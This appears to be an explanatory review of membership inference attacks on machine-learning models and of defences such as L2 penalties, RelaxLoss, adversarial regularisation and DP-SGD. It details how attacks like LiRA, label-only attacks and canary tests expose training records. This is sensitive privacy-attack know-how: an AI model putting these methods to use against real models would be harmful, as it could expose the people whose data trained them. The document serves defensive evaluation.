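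This matters most for models that developers keep updating with new data. A hospital that retrains a classifier every month on that month's patients might expect earlier patients to become harder to identify, and this experiment suggests that this is a safer assumption for a feed-forward network than for a recurrent one. But developers usually go through the whole training set in every epoch, so no record goes unseen for long. Because the models in the main comparison were trained this way, the experiment does little to explain why the recurrent ones leaked more.

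### Twenty steps or thirty-five

The agents give the clearest example of memorisation. On unseen maps, the recurrent and feed-forward agents both took about 35 steps to reach the green square. On training maps, the recurrent agent took about 20 steps, while the feed-forward agent still took about 35.

The reward reflects little of this difference. An agent that arrives in 20 steps earns 0.91, while one that takes 75% longer, arriving in 35 steps, earns 0.8425, only 7.42% less. Yang and colleagues point out that the recurrent agent memorised its maps even though doing so could raise its reward only slightly.

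A developer watching only the reward could easily miss the problem. Yang and colleagues describe both agents as appearing to have no generalisation gap after training. But measured in steps, the recurrent agent had a gap of 15 and the feed-forward agent had none, so they were not equally overfitted. The recurrent agent's greater exposure may be ordinary overfitting that the reward did not show.

The example also suggests a simpler attack. Someone who could watch the agent cross a map might infer membership by counting its steps, without seeing any probabilities. The main attack may also have used the number of steps, since a 20-step journey produces a shorter sequence of confidence vectors than a 35-step one. The paper does not mention cutting or padding the sequences to the same length.

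The difference between the agents may be largely due to this task. The feed-forward agent chooses each action from its current view, and two corridors in different places can look the same. The recurrent agent can recognise a map from its first few views and then follow a route it has learned. An image classifier receives the whole photograph at once, so recurrence does not give it the same advantage.

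### What the regularisation settings changed

For the image and translation models, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss and varied its coefficient, λ. For the agents, they varied ε_clip, which limits how much PPO gains from changing the policy in each round. They built a new attack for each setting, using shadow models with the same setting as the target.

The attacker in this study always adapted to the defence. This is a strength, because some regularisers look effective only when the attacker has trained on outputs from a differently regularised model.

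The paper plots the results as curves without giving the values at individual settings. The ranges in the table come from the scales of the plots, so they are approximate limits for the curves rather than results for particular models. The ranges for task performance cover both training and unseen data.

| | Image classification | Machine translation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | λ from about 0.001 to 0.01 | λ from about 0.001 to 1 | ε_clip from about 0.01 to 0.1 |
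| Task performance | Accuracy, about 70% to 100% | BLEU, about 40 to 100 | Reward, about 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Attack accuracy | About 50% to 70% | About 50% to 90% | About 70% to 90% |
| Feed-forward model | Attack highly sensitive to λ | Attack highly sensitive to λ | Less exposed; attack more sensitive to ε_clip |
| Recurrent model | Attack only marginally affected | Attack only marginally affected | More exposed; attack less sensitive to ε_clip |

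The findings for feed-forward image classifiers agree with the earlier experiments, in which a strong enough L2 penalty brought attack accuracy close to chance. The new result is that the same approach also helped protect a transformer trained to translate, but barely helped either recurrent model.

However, a large enough λ defeats attacks by ruining the model, so high sensitivity does not by itself mean good protection. To judge the defence, a developer needs to know how much accuracy the feed-forward models had lost by the time the attack weakened. Kaya and colleagues compared regularisers at the same loss of performance, but Yang and colleagues do not compare the architectures this way, although they plot task performance next to attack accuracy.

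Without each model's own accuracy at each setting, readers cannot tell which model is easier to protect. Suppose that raising λ lowers attack accuracy from 70% to 55% for one model and from 70% to 67% for another. If the first model's own accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the second's by only one, the second may just have needed a larger λ.

The range of λ for images also covers only a factor of ten. Kaya and colleagues needed a λ of 0.1, ten times the highest value marked on Yang and colleagues' scale, to bring their attacks near chance on CIFAR-10. ReNet might have responded more to a penalty of that size. The translation models had a much wider range of λ, up to about 1, so this objection is weaker for the bidirectional LSTM.

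### Clipping the agents

Attack accuracy stayed well above chance for both agents over the whole range of ε_clip. Most of that range is below the default of 0.2, so the limits were tighter than a developer would normally choose. Tighter clipping alone was therefore not an adequate defence for either agent.

Both agents' rewards on unseen maps also changed noticeably with ε_clip, so any fall in attack accuracy could come from incomplete training rather than better generalisation. Yang and colleagues could have separated these effects by training every agent to the same reward.

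The study bases its claim that the recurrent agent responded less to clipping on the slopes of the two lines. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the claims about images and translation, because the slopes come from agents trained on 16 maps, and a few maps that are unusually easy or hard to recognise could change either slope.

The study varied regularisation in all three tasks, but it tested two methods, an L2 penalty and clipping. Clipping restricts only the changes within each round, so the clipping results should not count as a third test of the L2 penalty.

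### Was the same λ equally strong?

Comparing two architectures at the same λ makes sense only if the penalty restricts both about equally. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that it did.

The abstract describes the method as weight regularisation, which normally means penalising a network's parameters. But the section on the experiment describes a penalty on node activations, the values that units output when the network processes a record. These are different regularisers, because a penalty on activations depends on the record as well as the network, rather than on the network alone.

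*Engineering Artificial Intelligence Systems for Privacy* (Gohari, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that reprints the study as a chapter, repeats the description of activations. That makes a writing error somewhat less likely, although the dissertation may simply have copied the original text.

If the penalty did apply to activations, it could have been far weaker for the recurrent networks. An LSTM cell's output always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the activations in a convolutional network such as ResNet101 can be much larger and more numerous. For example, if one network has 10,000 activations of size 2 and another has 400 of size 0.5, their L2 norms (the square root of the sum of squares) are 200 and 10. With λ at 0.01, the penalty adds 2 to the first network's loss and 0.1 to the second's.

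The recurrent models would then have responded weakly to λ because the penalty was weak, not because regularisation has little effect on them. These numbers are invented. The real difference could be larger or smaller, and the paper does not report the size of the penalty for any model.

A penalty on parameters would not guarantee equally strong regularisation either. The two image models had almost the same number of parameters, but an LSTM uses the same parameters at every step of a sequence, so shrinking one of them changes the calculation at every step. Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet101 with Keras and ReNet with PyTorch, and the built-in L2 options in these libraries differ by a factor of two for the same λ.

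The learning rates for the image models differed by a factor of ten, and all the image and translation models used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's updates. It is hard to predict how the learning rate and Adam interact with the penalty, so it is unclear which image model they favoured.

The translation models may have had other regularisation. The appendix lists a dropout rate of 20% for the LSTM shadow model and default settings for the transformer. If so, the λ in the plots measures only what was added to the existing regularisation, and a model that started with more might respond less to changes in λ.

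A fairer test would tune λ separately for each network and compare attack accuracy when the networks perform equally well on unseen data. If the recurrent models still leaked more, that would be much stronger evidence that they are harder to protect.

### How much data did the models have?

The main text and the appendix give different sizes for the training sets. In the main text, the target model trains on half of each dataset, which is 25,000 photographs or 15,000 sentence pairs. In the appendix, the image models train on 10,000 photographs and the translation shadow model trains on 5,000 sentence pairs.

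The main text and appendix also differ on the length of training. The main text says each shadow model trained for as many epochs as the target, up to 100, while the appendix gives 20 epochs for the translation shadow model. The appendix may describe only some of the experiments, but it does not specify which.

These differences affect the level of attack accuracy more than they affect the comparison between architectures. Shokri and colleagues found that their attack on CIFAR-10 became less precise as the target's training set grew, so a model trained on 10,000 photographs should be easier to attack than one trained on 25,000. If both models in a pair had the same data, as the paper says, neither had an unfair advantage. But the attack accuracies are not a sound basis for estimating the risk for a model trained on much more data.

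### Adding noise instead

Yang and colleagues also tested two defences based on differential privacy. Both use random noise, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit on any one record's influence. This ε is unrelated to the clipping parameter.

The first defence, DP-SGD, adds noise to the gradients at every training step. The second, called the Gaussian privacy module, trains the model normally and then adds noise once to the finished parameters, so a developer can change the amount of noise without retraining the model.

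To compare the costs, they measured utility loss:

utility loss = 1 − (performance with noise ÷ performance without noise)

Utility loss is the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% is a loss of 10%. The recurrent model lost more utility than the feed-forward model at every noise level tested, with both defences and in all three tasks.

They report that adding noise after training reduced attack accuracy to roughly 50% for a utility loss below 10%. This defence could achieve an ε below 5 with a utility loss under 10%, while DP-SGD could achieve an ε below 10 with a utility loss under 15%.

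Noise could protect recurrent models by reducing attack accuracy to chance where λ had hardly any effect, but the trade-off was worse than for feed-forward models.

Adding noise after training gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary differential privacy. The amount of noise a model needs depends on its sensitivity, the furthest that changing one record can move the trained parameters. Yang and colleagues proved an upper limit on this distance for a modified training algorithm, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so using it would mean adding far too much noise.

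They therefore estimated the sensitivity by training 500 pairs of models on datasets that differed in one record and taking the largest distance between the parameters of any pair. For the image models, the estimate was 0.0135 for ResNet101 and 0.0132 for ReNet. By the paper's formula, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would give ReNet an ε of about 2.3, with δ at 0.0001.

Such a guarantee covers typical data rather than all possible data. With 500 pairs, it may fail for up to about 8% of the dataset pairs the source could produce. The people whose records influence a model most are the most likely to fall outside the guarantee, and membership inference attacks also expose them the most.

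The comparison between architectures is more careful here than for λ, because Yang and colleagues adjusted the training settings until the estimated sensitivities of the two models in each pair differed by at most 2.3%. The same noise therefore gave both models nearly the same formal protection. Recurrent networks may lose more utility because they use each noisy parameter repeatedly when processing a sequence.

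The translation result is harder to interpret. For these experiments, Yang and colleagues replaced the earlier translation models with BERT, fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs from a larger English–French collection. They compared BERT, a transformer, with a recurrent model that the paper does not describe.

### One run of each experiment

Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs and show no error bars, so a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two points on a curve would appear again in a second run.

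The recurrent model was more exposed in all three pairs. This consistency strengthens the evidence a little, but it would occur one time in eight if each result were a coin toss. The recurrent model was also more exposed at many training lengths, although these are not independent tests because the researchers used the same data and architectures throughout.

Chance could have a particularly large effect on the agents' results. The attacker collected 12,800 trajectories to train the attack model, but the targets trained on only 16 maps. If the test used those 16 maps and 16 others, and the attack gave the same answer for every trajectory on a given map, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.

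More repeats would not show whether recurrence caused the differences in results, because each task has only one feed-forward and one recurrent network, and these differ in much more than whether they contain loops. For example, ResNet101 detects local patterns with convolutional layers, while ReNet processes the image by sweeping across it. Testing several networks of each kind would show whether recurrence itself matters.

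No other study discussed here repeats the comparison. Gohari's dissertation gives the same account of the regularisation experiment, with no additional runs or error bars, so it is not a replication.

The closest result from another task is in speech recognition. *Evaluating the vulnerability of end to end automation speech recognition models* reports that strong regularisation reduced overall attack accuracy to almost 50%, although the attacker could still identify utterances from a quarter of the speakers with high precision. Speech recognisers may be recurrent or feed-forward. If these were recurrent, the fall in overall accuracy would be evidence against the claim that regularisation helps recurrent networks only marginally.

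## Does low attack accuracy show that a regularised model is private?

Low attack accuracy does not show that a regularised model is private. It shows only that one method could not reliably tell members from non-members. The model leaks at least as much as any attack extracts from it, and a better attack may extract more.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, researchers ran both versions of LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that tests each record separately, on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with several regularisers at once. Offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.493, slightly worse than guessing. Online LiRA, which also uses shadow models trained on the record, had an AUC of 0.658 against the same classifiers. A developer who ran only the offline version would have concluded that regularisation had removed the leak.

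### Averages hide exposed records

Suppose a test set has 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A identifies 100 of the members with certainty and guesses at random for every other record. On average, it classifies 5,050 members and 5,000 non-members correctly, so its accuracy is 50.25%. Attack B has a 50.25% chance of classifying any given record correctly, so its accuracy is the same.

The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% distinguishes attack A, which can identify 100 members without a false positive, from attack B, which cannot identify anyone with confidence. At that rate, attack A finds its 100 members and about ten more by chance, or 1.1% of all members, while attack B finds about 0.1%. If a developer raised λ until attack accuracy fell from 60% to 50.25%, the defence would look complete, but 100 people might still be exposed.

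Carlini and colleagues use a similar pair of attacks to argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of privacy. Their loss-threshold attack was 60% accurate on CIFAR-10 but was good only at recognising non-members. It was right about every photograph in the 1% with the highest losses, but about only 48% of those in the 1% with the lowest losses, which it labelled members most confidently.

Accuracy can rank attacks in the wrong order. An attack by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about outliers was 53.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.4% for the loss-threshold attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the outlier attack found 2.2% of members and the loss-threshold attack found none.

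The generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, is also an unreliable guide to privacy. Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of various sizes with different optimisers and data augmentation. Networks with larger gaps tended to leak more, but some with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in the share of members that LiRA identified. More accurate networks also tended to be more vulnerable to the attack.

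### Attacks that do not fit the defence

An attack can also fail because the attacker prepared for a different model. In an invented example, the attacker trains shadow models without regularisation. These models typically give the correct class a probability of 0.99 for members and 0.90 for non-members, so the attack model learns a cut-off of about 0.95. The target has a strong L2 penalty and gives 0.85 to members and 0.75 to non-members. The attack therefore labels every record a non-member, and its accuracy is 50%. If the shadow models had used the same penalty, the attack model would have learned a cut-off of about 0.80, which separates the target's members from non-members as well as 0.95 did for the original shadow models.

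Carlini and colleagues varied the target's training procedure and the attacker's guess about it to measure how much wrong guesses weaken an attack. Guessing the wrong optimiser made little difference, and data augmentation mattered most. They trained targets with no augmentation, with mirrored images, with mirrored and shifted images, or with both changes plus cutout, which blanks out part of each image. LiRA worked best when the shadow models used the same augmentation as the target. Even then, stronger augmentation made the target harder to attack, so some of the protection did not depend on the attacker guessing wrong.

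The attacker's queries should also match the augmentation used in training. Querying altered copies of each photograph improves LiRA, and adding just the mirror image gave most of that improvement.

Carlini and colleagues did not test wrong guesses about λ or the dropout rate. Salem and colleagues changed their shadow model's regularisation parameters along with its batch size and number of hidden units. Neither study therefore shows how much a wrong guess about regularisation strength alone lowers the attack's accuracy. A developer should still test with matched shadow models, because a real attacker can try several settings or use the same commercial service as the target.

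Testing the privacy of some training methods requires a different attack. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) studied classifiers built by self-supervised learning. This method first trains an encoder, without labels, to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph. It then trains a simple classifier on those representations. Standard LiRA uses the classifier's output, but most of the memorisation happens in the encoder.

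Aerni and colleagues therefore ran LiRA on the similarity between the representations of two altered copies instead of on the classifier's confidence. For MoCo, one such method, this raised the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 2.0% to 3.6% when the attacker saw only the classifier's outputs. With direct access to the encoder, the share was 23.6%.

### When only the confidence changes

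Some defences, such as rounding the confidence vector or raising the temperature after training, make a model's probabilities less informative without changing its predicted labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that models with such defences are still vulnerable to an attacker who uses only the labels.

A label-only attack can test how easily small changes to an input change the model's answer. The attacker submits many slightly altered copies of a photograph and records which ones the model classifies correctly. A model might correctly classify all 18 copies of a training photograph but only 13 copies of a similar one it wasn't trained on. Flattening the probabilities would not change either count.

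Aerni and colleagues attacked HAMP, a defence that trains a model with label smoothing and another regulariser. HAMP then replaces each confidence vector with random values that preserve only the ranking of the classes, which hides the model's confidence. LiRA found 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A label-only attack that used 18 altered copies of each photograph found nearly three times as many.

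Hiding the confidence still gave some protection. When Aerni and colleagues tested deliberately mislabelled photographs, LiRA found more than twice as many members with the final step removed as the label-only attack found with it in place. They suspect that a label-only attack with more queries could close this gap. Unlike confidence masking, a strong L2 penalty changes what the model learns, and it does protect against label-only attacks.

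Kaya and colleagues looked for hidden differences with a measure they call distance-to-confident. They start with a photograph and change its pixels in small steps that lower the model's loss, until the loss is below the model's median training loss. The distance is the largest change to any pixel. Photographs from the training set should need smaller changes, because the model has already learned to be confident about them.

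The distance gap compares the average distances for the two groups:

distance gap = (average for unseen photographs − average for training photographs) ÷ average for unseen photographs

For the unregularised CIFAR-10 model, the averages were 2.2 and 1.0 thousandths, a gap of 54.5%. The table gives the gap for each regulariser at the setting that most weakened the loss-threshold attack, among settings where the model lost less than 15% of its accuracy. The advantage for early stopping is calculated from the reported relative reduction.

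| Regulariser | Loss-threshold attack's advantage | Distance gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 54.5% |
| Random cropping | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Spatial dropout | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Distillation | 5.4% | 22.2% |
| Early stopping | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Weight decay | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Dropout | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| Label smoothing | 19.3% | 37.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.7% | 55.6% |

Random cropping did well on both attack advantage and distance gap. Distillation reduced the attack's advantage to 5.4% but left a distance gap of 22.2%. Gaussian noise nearly halved the advantage without reducing the gap. Kaya and colleagues suggest that noise only obscures where the model is confident and does not prevent overfitting. Dropout left a larger advantage than distillation did, but less than half the distance gap.

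Combining regularisers did not reliably solve the problem. On CIFAR-100, cropping with distillation cut the attack's advantage to about 5% but left a gap of 22%. Cropping with very early stopping almost eliminated the gap, but the model lost 46% of its accuracy.

The distance gap is a warning sign, but it only compares two averages. The individual distances may overlap so much that an attacker could identify hardly anyone. For the distilled CIFAR-10 model, the averages were 0.0045 and 0.0035, which differ by one step in the procedure. Measuring the distance also requires the model's gradients, although Kaya and colleagues think an attacker could estimate it from queries. They left building such an attack to later work. Their results are good evidence that distillation leaves a difference between members and non-members, but they do not show how much an attacker could gain from it.

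### The most exposed records

Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over members. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence they call "name and shame", which publishes whether one chosen person was in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. With a large enough test set, any measure averaged over all records would show almost no leakage, even though the chosen person would have no privacy.

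They then measured how exposed individual CIFAR-10 photographs were, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data. For each photograph, they set a threshold that gave false positives in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it, then counted how often LiRA recognised it in the models trained with it. LiRA recognised the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time, although the usual calculation over all photographs gave a true-positive rate of only 4%. The most exposed photographs tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

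Few developers could train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose canaries, which are records chosen or altered to behave like the most exposed ones. They gave 500 photographs random wrong labels and trained 64 models, each on a random half of these canaries. This gives 16,000 tests on non-members, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 16 mistakes. Results for the canaries closely matched those for the single most exposed photograph. Testing the 500 most exposed natural photographs together gave only 63%, because exposure fell steeply after the first few.

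The next table compares the share of members found among ordinary records and among canaries, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack on ordinary records is standard LiRA, and the attack on canaries is the best one tried on each defence.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Ordinary records | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
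| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Distillation on synthetic images | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

The standard model already used two common regularisers, a weight decay of 0.0005 and training on shifted and mirrored photographs, but every canary was still identifiable. RelaxLoss is closer to a regulariser designed for privacy. It changes the update to push the loss back up when the average loss on a batch of training records falls below a chosen floor. On ordinary records, it cut the share of members identified to a sixth, but LiRA still identified nearly three-quarters of the canaries.

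Distillation on synthetic images looked like the best defence on ordinary records, but it was the second-worst for the canaries. The final model trained only on generated images, which were labelled by a model trained on real photographs.

The right choice of canaries depends on the defence. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then teaches a final model about each record using only predictions from models that did not train on it. With mislabelled photographs alone as canaries, the attack had a true-positive rate of 13.8%. The rate rose to 52.7% when the training data could also contain a correctly labelled copy of each photograph. A model that had learned the wrong label could pass it to the final model through its prediction for the copy. Aerni and colleagues found near-duplicates with different labels in the original CIFAR-10 data, so the situation is not purely artificial.

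Defences can also look good because researchers compare them with a poor alternative. DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, never exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the original evaluations of these defences. Aerni and colleagues tuned it to 91.1% by giving up any meaningful formal privacy guarantee, and it still exposed far fewer canaries than the other defences. But raising its accuracy to 91.8% increased the share of canaries found to 63.2%.

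These experiments used only CIFAR-10, and a deliberately mislabelled photograph is an extreme record. But medical data also contain coding errors and patients with rare combinations of conditions, so a hospital cannot assume that its training data have no comparably unusual records.

### How much could a realistic attacker do?

*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* measures how much earlier results overstate what a realistic attacker could do with LiRA.

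The researchers compared a CIFAR-10 classifier like Carlini and colleagues' with a more regularised one. They doubled weight decay to 0.001, added 10% dropout and used more varied augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members that online LiRA identified fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When they also started from a pretrained network, that share fell to 0.5% and test accuracy rose to 97.0%.

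The shadow models used the same regularisation as the target, so a mismatch between them does not explain the fall in attack accuracy. The regularisers had brought the model's losses on training and unseen photographs much closer together. In the original classifier, the average loss on unseen photographs was 71 times the average training loss, although accuracy on the two sets differed by only six percentage points. In the more heavily regularised classifier, the ratio was 1.9. The researchers found that this ratio closely tracked LiRA's success, so developers can use it as a first check that needs little compute.

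The researchers also set the threshold in advance, as a real attacker must, using the shadow models to target a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Against the more heavily regularised classifier, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. Precision averaged 91% if 10% of the tested records were members, but 67% if only 1% were, which means a third of the records labelled as members would be non-members.

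This is a fair objection to treating LiRA's best results as the risk to a typical person, but it is less reassuring about the most exposed people. A version of LiRA that uses one variance for all records found 0.64% of members, or about 160 of 25,000, with a false-positive rate near 0.002%. Its precision averaged 97% when 10% of the records were members and 80% when 1% were. An attacker could choose this version. The researchers also did not test canaries, which might have been far easier to identify.

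They also found that LiRA did not flag the same photographs each time. They repeated the experiment 12 times with different random seeds, training 256 models each time. LiRA flagged 4,833 photographs as members in at least one repetition, but only 367 in all 12. Even the set of the nine most exposed photographs changed from one repetition to the next. The overall ranking was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between repetitions.

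Such instability makes it hard for a developer to find the exposed records in one experiment and remove them. It does not protect the people whose records a particular model exposes, because an attacker needs to succeed only against the released model. In at least one repetition, LiRA recognised 401 photographs in at least half of the 128 models that had trained on them, with no false positives in the 128 that had not. Strong regularisation made exposure rarer and less predictable, but some records were still highly exposed.

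The realistic tests also don't support using average accuracy to measure privacy. Against the original classifier, a single threshold for all records had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.600 compared with 0.556). But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold found only 0.1% of members, while offline LiRA found 3.3%. A developer should estimate a realistic attacker's precision and also test the most exposed records, because a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

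### What a test of regularisation strength should report

For each setting, including no added regularisation, a sound test would report:

- the model's accuracy and average loss on training and unseen records, with the ratio of the two losses
- the full ROC curve and the share of members found at false-positive rates such as 0.1% and 0.001%, as well as attack accuracy
- results for the loss-threshold attack, online LiRA and a label-only attack, with shadow models trained at the same setting as the target
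- the share of canaries found, with canaries chosen to suit the regulariser
- precision when members make up 1%, 10% and 50% of the records, using thresholds from the shadow models
- the variation between repeated training runs
- results for a well-tuned alternative defence at the same test accuracy.

It would also state the number of non-members tested, which limits how low a false-positive rate the test can measure.

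This much testing is practical on a small dataset. Training 64 models at each of five values of λ would require 320 models, which would take 32 hours to train one after another at six minutes each. Each model can serve as the target once while the other 63 at the same setting act as its shadow models, so the same 320 models can also be used to measure how much the results vary between runs.

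## How does ordinary regularisation compare with defences built for privacy?

Ordinary regularisation can protect against known attacks about as well as defences designed for privacy, sometimes with a smaller loss of accuracy. Only differential privacy limits what every attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented, but a limit tight enough to give meaningful protection still makes most models noticeably less accurate.

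### Adversarial regularisation

An L2 penalty discourages large parameters whether or not they reveal anything about membership. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, instead penalise the success of an attack. They train the classifier f and an attack model h against each other, with the objective

minimise over f: L(f) + λ × (maximum over h of G)

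L is the classifier's average loss on its training records, and λ sets how much the attack's gain, G, counts against that loss. If h gives each record a probability of membership,

G = ½ × (average of log h on members) + ½ × (average of log(1 − h) on non-members)

A perfect attack model has a gain of 0, and one that always answers 0.5 has a gain of −0.69. Training alternates between the two models:

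1. Draw a batch of training records and a batch of reference records, which come from the same population but are not in the training set.
2. Update the attack model so that it better separates the classifier's outputs on the two batches. Repeat this and the previous step a set number of times.
3. Draw a fresh batch of training records and update the classifier to reduce its loss plus λ × log h on those records.
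4. Return to the first step.

In an invented example, the classifier can give a training record's correct class a probability of 0.99 or 0.90, and the attack model then gives the record a 90% or 60% probability of being a member, respectively. Training favours the option with the lower total in step 3. With λ = 3, the totals are −0.31 for 0.99 and −1.43 for 0.90, so training favours 0.90. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.00 and 0.05, so it favours 0.99.

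The next table shows results for the 100-class purchase data. The last column is the gap attack's accuracy, calculated with Bentley and colleagues' formula. This attack labels every correctly classified record a member.

| Regulariser | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Neural-network attack | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.1% | 67.6% | 60% |
| Adversarial, λ = 1 | 98.7% | 78.3% | 57.0% | 60% |
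| Adversarial, λ = 3 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.8% | 58% |
| Adversarial, λ = 10 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 53% |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 86% | 81.3% | 60% | 52% |
| L2, λ = 0.005 | 74% | 70.2% | 56% | 52% |
| L2, λ = 0.01 | 34% | 32.1% | 50.6% | 51% |

Nasr and colleagues report that an L2 penalty strong enough to bring their attack close to chance cut test accuracy to 32.1%, while adversarial regularisation kept it at 76.5%. But at λ = 3 the gap attack is more accurate than the neural-network attack that the classifier trained against. Adversarial regularisation still has a lead when each defence is judged by the better of the two attacks, but the lead is much smaller than the original comparison suggests. With test accuracy at about 70%, the better attack is 53% accurate against adversarial regularisation and 56% accurate against the L2 penalty.

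The neural-network attack was weaker still on CIFAR-100. One undefended classifier was 99% accurate on its training photographs and 44.7% accurate on unseen ones, so the gap attack would be 77% accurate, but the reported accuracy of the neural-network attack was 53.2%. This may be partly because the scoring averages the probability that the attack model gives to the right answer. An attack model that gave every member 0.6 and every non-member 0.4 would score 60%, although a threshold of 0.5 would classify every record correctly.

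The defence also needs a lot of extra data. With 20,000 training records, the attack was 59.2% accurate when the developer had 1,000 reference records and 51.6% accurate when the developer had 20,000. A developer with that many spare records could instead use them to train a better classifier.

Adversarial regularisation looked weaker against later attacks. In *RelaxLoss*, Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022) found that it worked against a neural-network attack but hardly at all against other types, such as thresholds on the loss or entropy. They note that Song and Mittal had found the same. Even if the method made members as a group look exactly like non-members as a group, LiRA could still identify an individual member because it tests each record separately.

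### RelaxLoss

RelaxLoss needs no attack model or reference data. Ordinary training pushes the loss on members towards zero, a level that non-members cannot reach. Chen and colleagues instead choose a target loss, α, that is more achievable for unseen records, and hold the training loss near it. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. If the average loss is at least α, take an ordinary training step.
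2. If it is below α and the epoch is even-numbered, take a step in the opposite direction, which raises the loss.
3. If it is below α and the epoch is odd-numbered, train on softened labels. These keep the model's current probability for the correct class and divide the rest evenly among the wrong classes.

The softened labels are meant to prevent mistakes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the first class is correct. The softened label is (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), so training on it makes the correct class the most likely without raising its probability.

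The reverse steps tend to raise high losses more than low ones, which spreads out the members' losses so that they overlap more with non-members' losses. On CIFAR-10, a loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.84 after ordinary training, 0.67 with α = 0.5 and 0.57 with α = 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 37% on the correct class.

Chen and colleagues then chose α to give the lowest attack AUC without reducing test accuracy. The table shows the most accurate attack in each case. An adapted attacker trains shadow models with RelaxLoss at the same settings. The gap attack is again calculated from the model's training and test accuracy.

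| Target | Test accuracy, before and after | Attack, no defence | Attack, not adapted | Attack, adapted | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 70.5%, 73.8% | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 73.8%, 74.4% | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 33.2%, 35.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 41.4%, 41.4% | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 79% |
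| Hospital records | 52.3%, 55.3% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 56% |
| Purchases | 89.1%, 89.1% | 65.7% | 50.1% | 56.0% | 55% |

The column of 50% results is misleading. The defended VGG11 model was 99.7% accurate on its CIFAR-100 training photographs and 41.4% accurate on unseen ones, so an attacker without shadow models could reach 79% accuracy by guessing that every correctly classified photograph was in the training set. The unadapted attacks probably failed because their thresholds came from undefended models with much lower losses.

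The adapted results still show a large improvement for most targets, with no loss of test accuracy. RelaxLoss also did better than the ordinary regularisers in the same experiments. Early stopping was generally the best of these regularisers, but at equal test accuracy RelaxLoss lowered the attack's AUC by up to a further 26% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100.

Those are average measures, and most of the mislabelled photographs in the tests by Aerni and colleagues remained exposed despite RelaxLoss. Chen and colleagues had found RelaxLoss about 16% more accurate than DP-SGD, in relative terms, on CIFAR-10 at the same level of protection. In the tests by Aerni and colleagues, however, a better-tuned version of DP-SGD beat RelaxLoss on both accuracy and privacy.

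### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits how far any one record can move the model and then hides that movement with noise. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes it as the state of the art in differentially private training and notes that Google and Meta have both used it. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every training record the same small chance of inclusion.
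2. Calculate the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C ÷ ‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a normal curve with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
6. After the last update, calculate the total ε for a chosen δ from the noise level σ, the chance of inclusion and the number of updates.

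If C and σ are both 1, clipping leaves a typical record's gradient of length 0.5 unchanged and shrinks a mislabelled record's gradient of length 8 to length 1. The noise is then about as large as the most that either record can contribute. A pattern shared by 500 records in the batch can move the sum by up to 500, so the model can still learn it.

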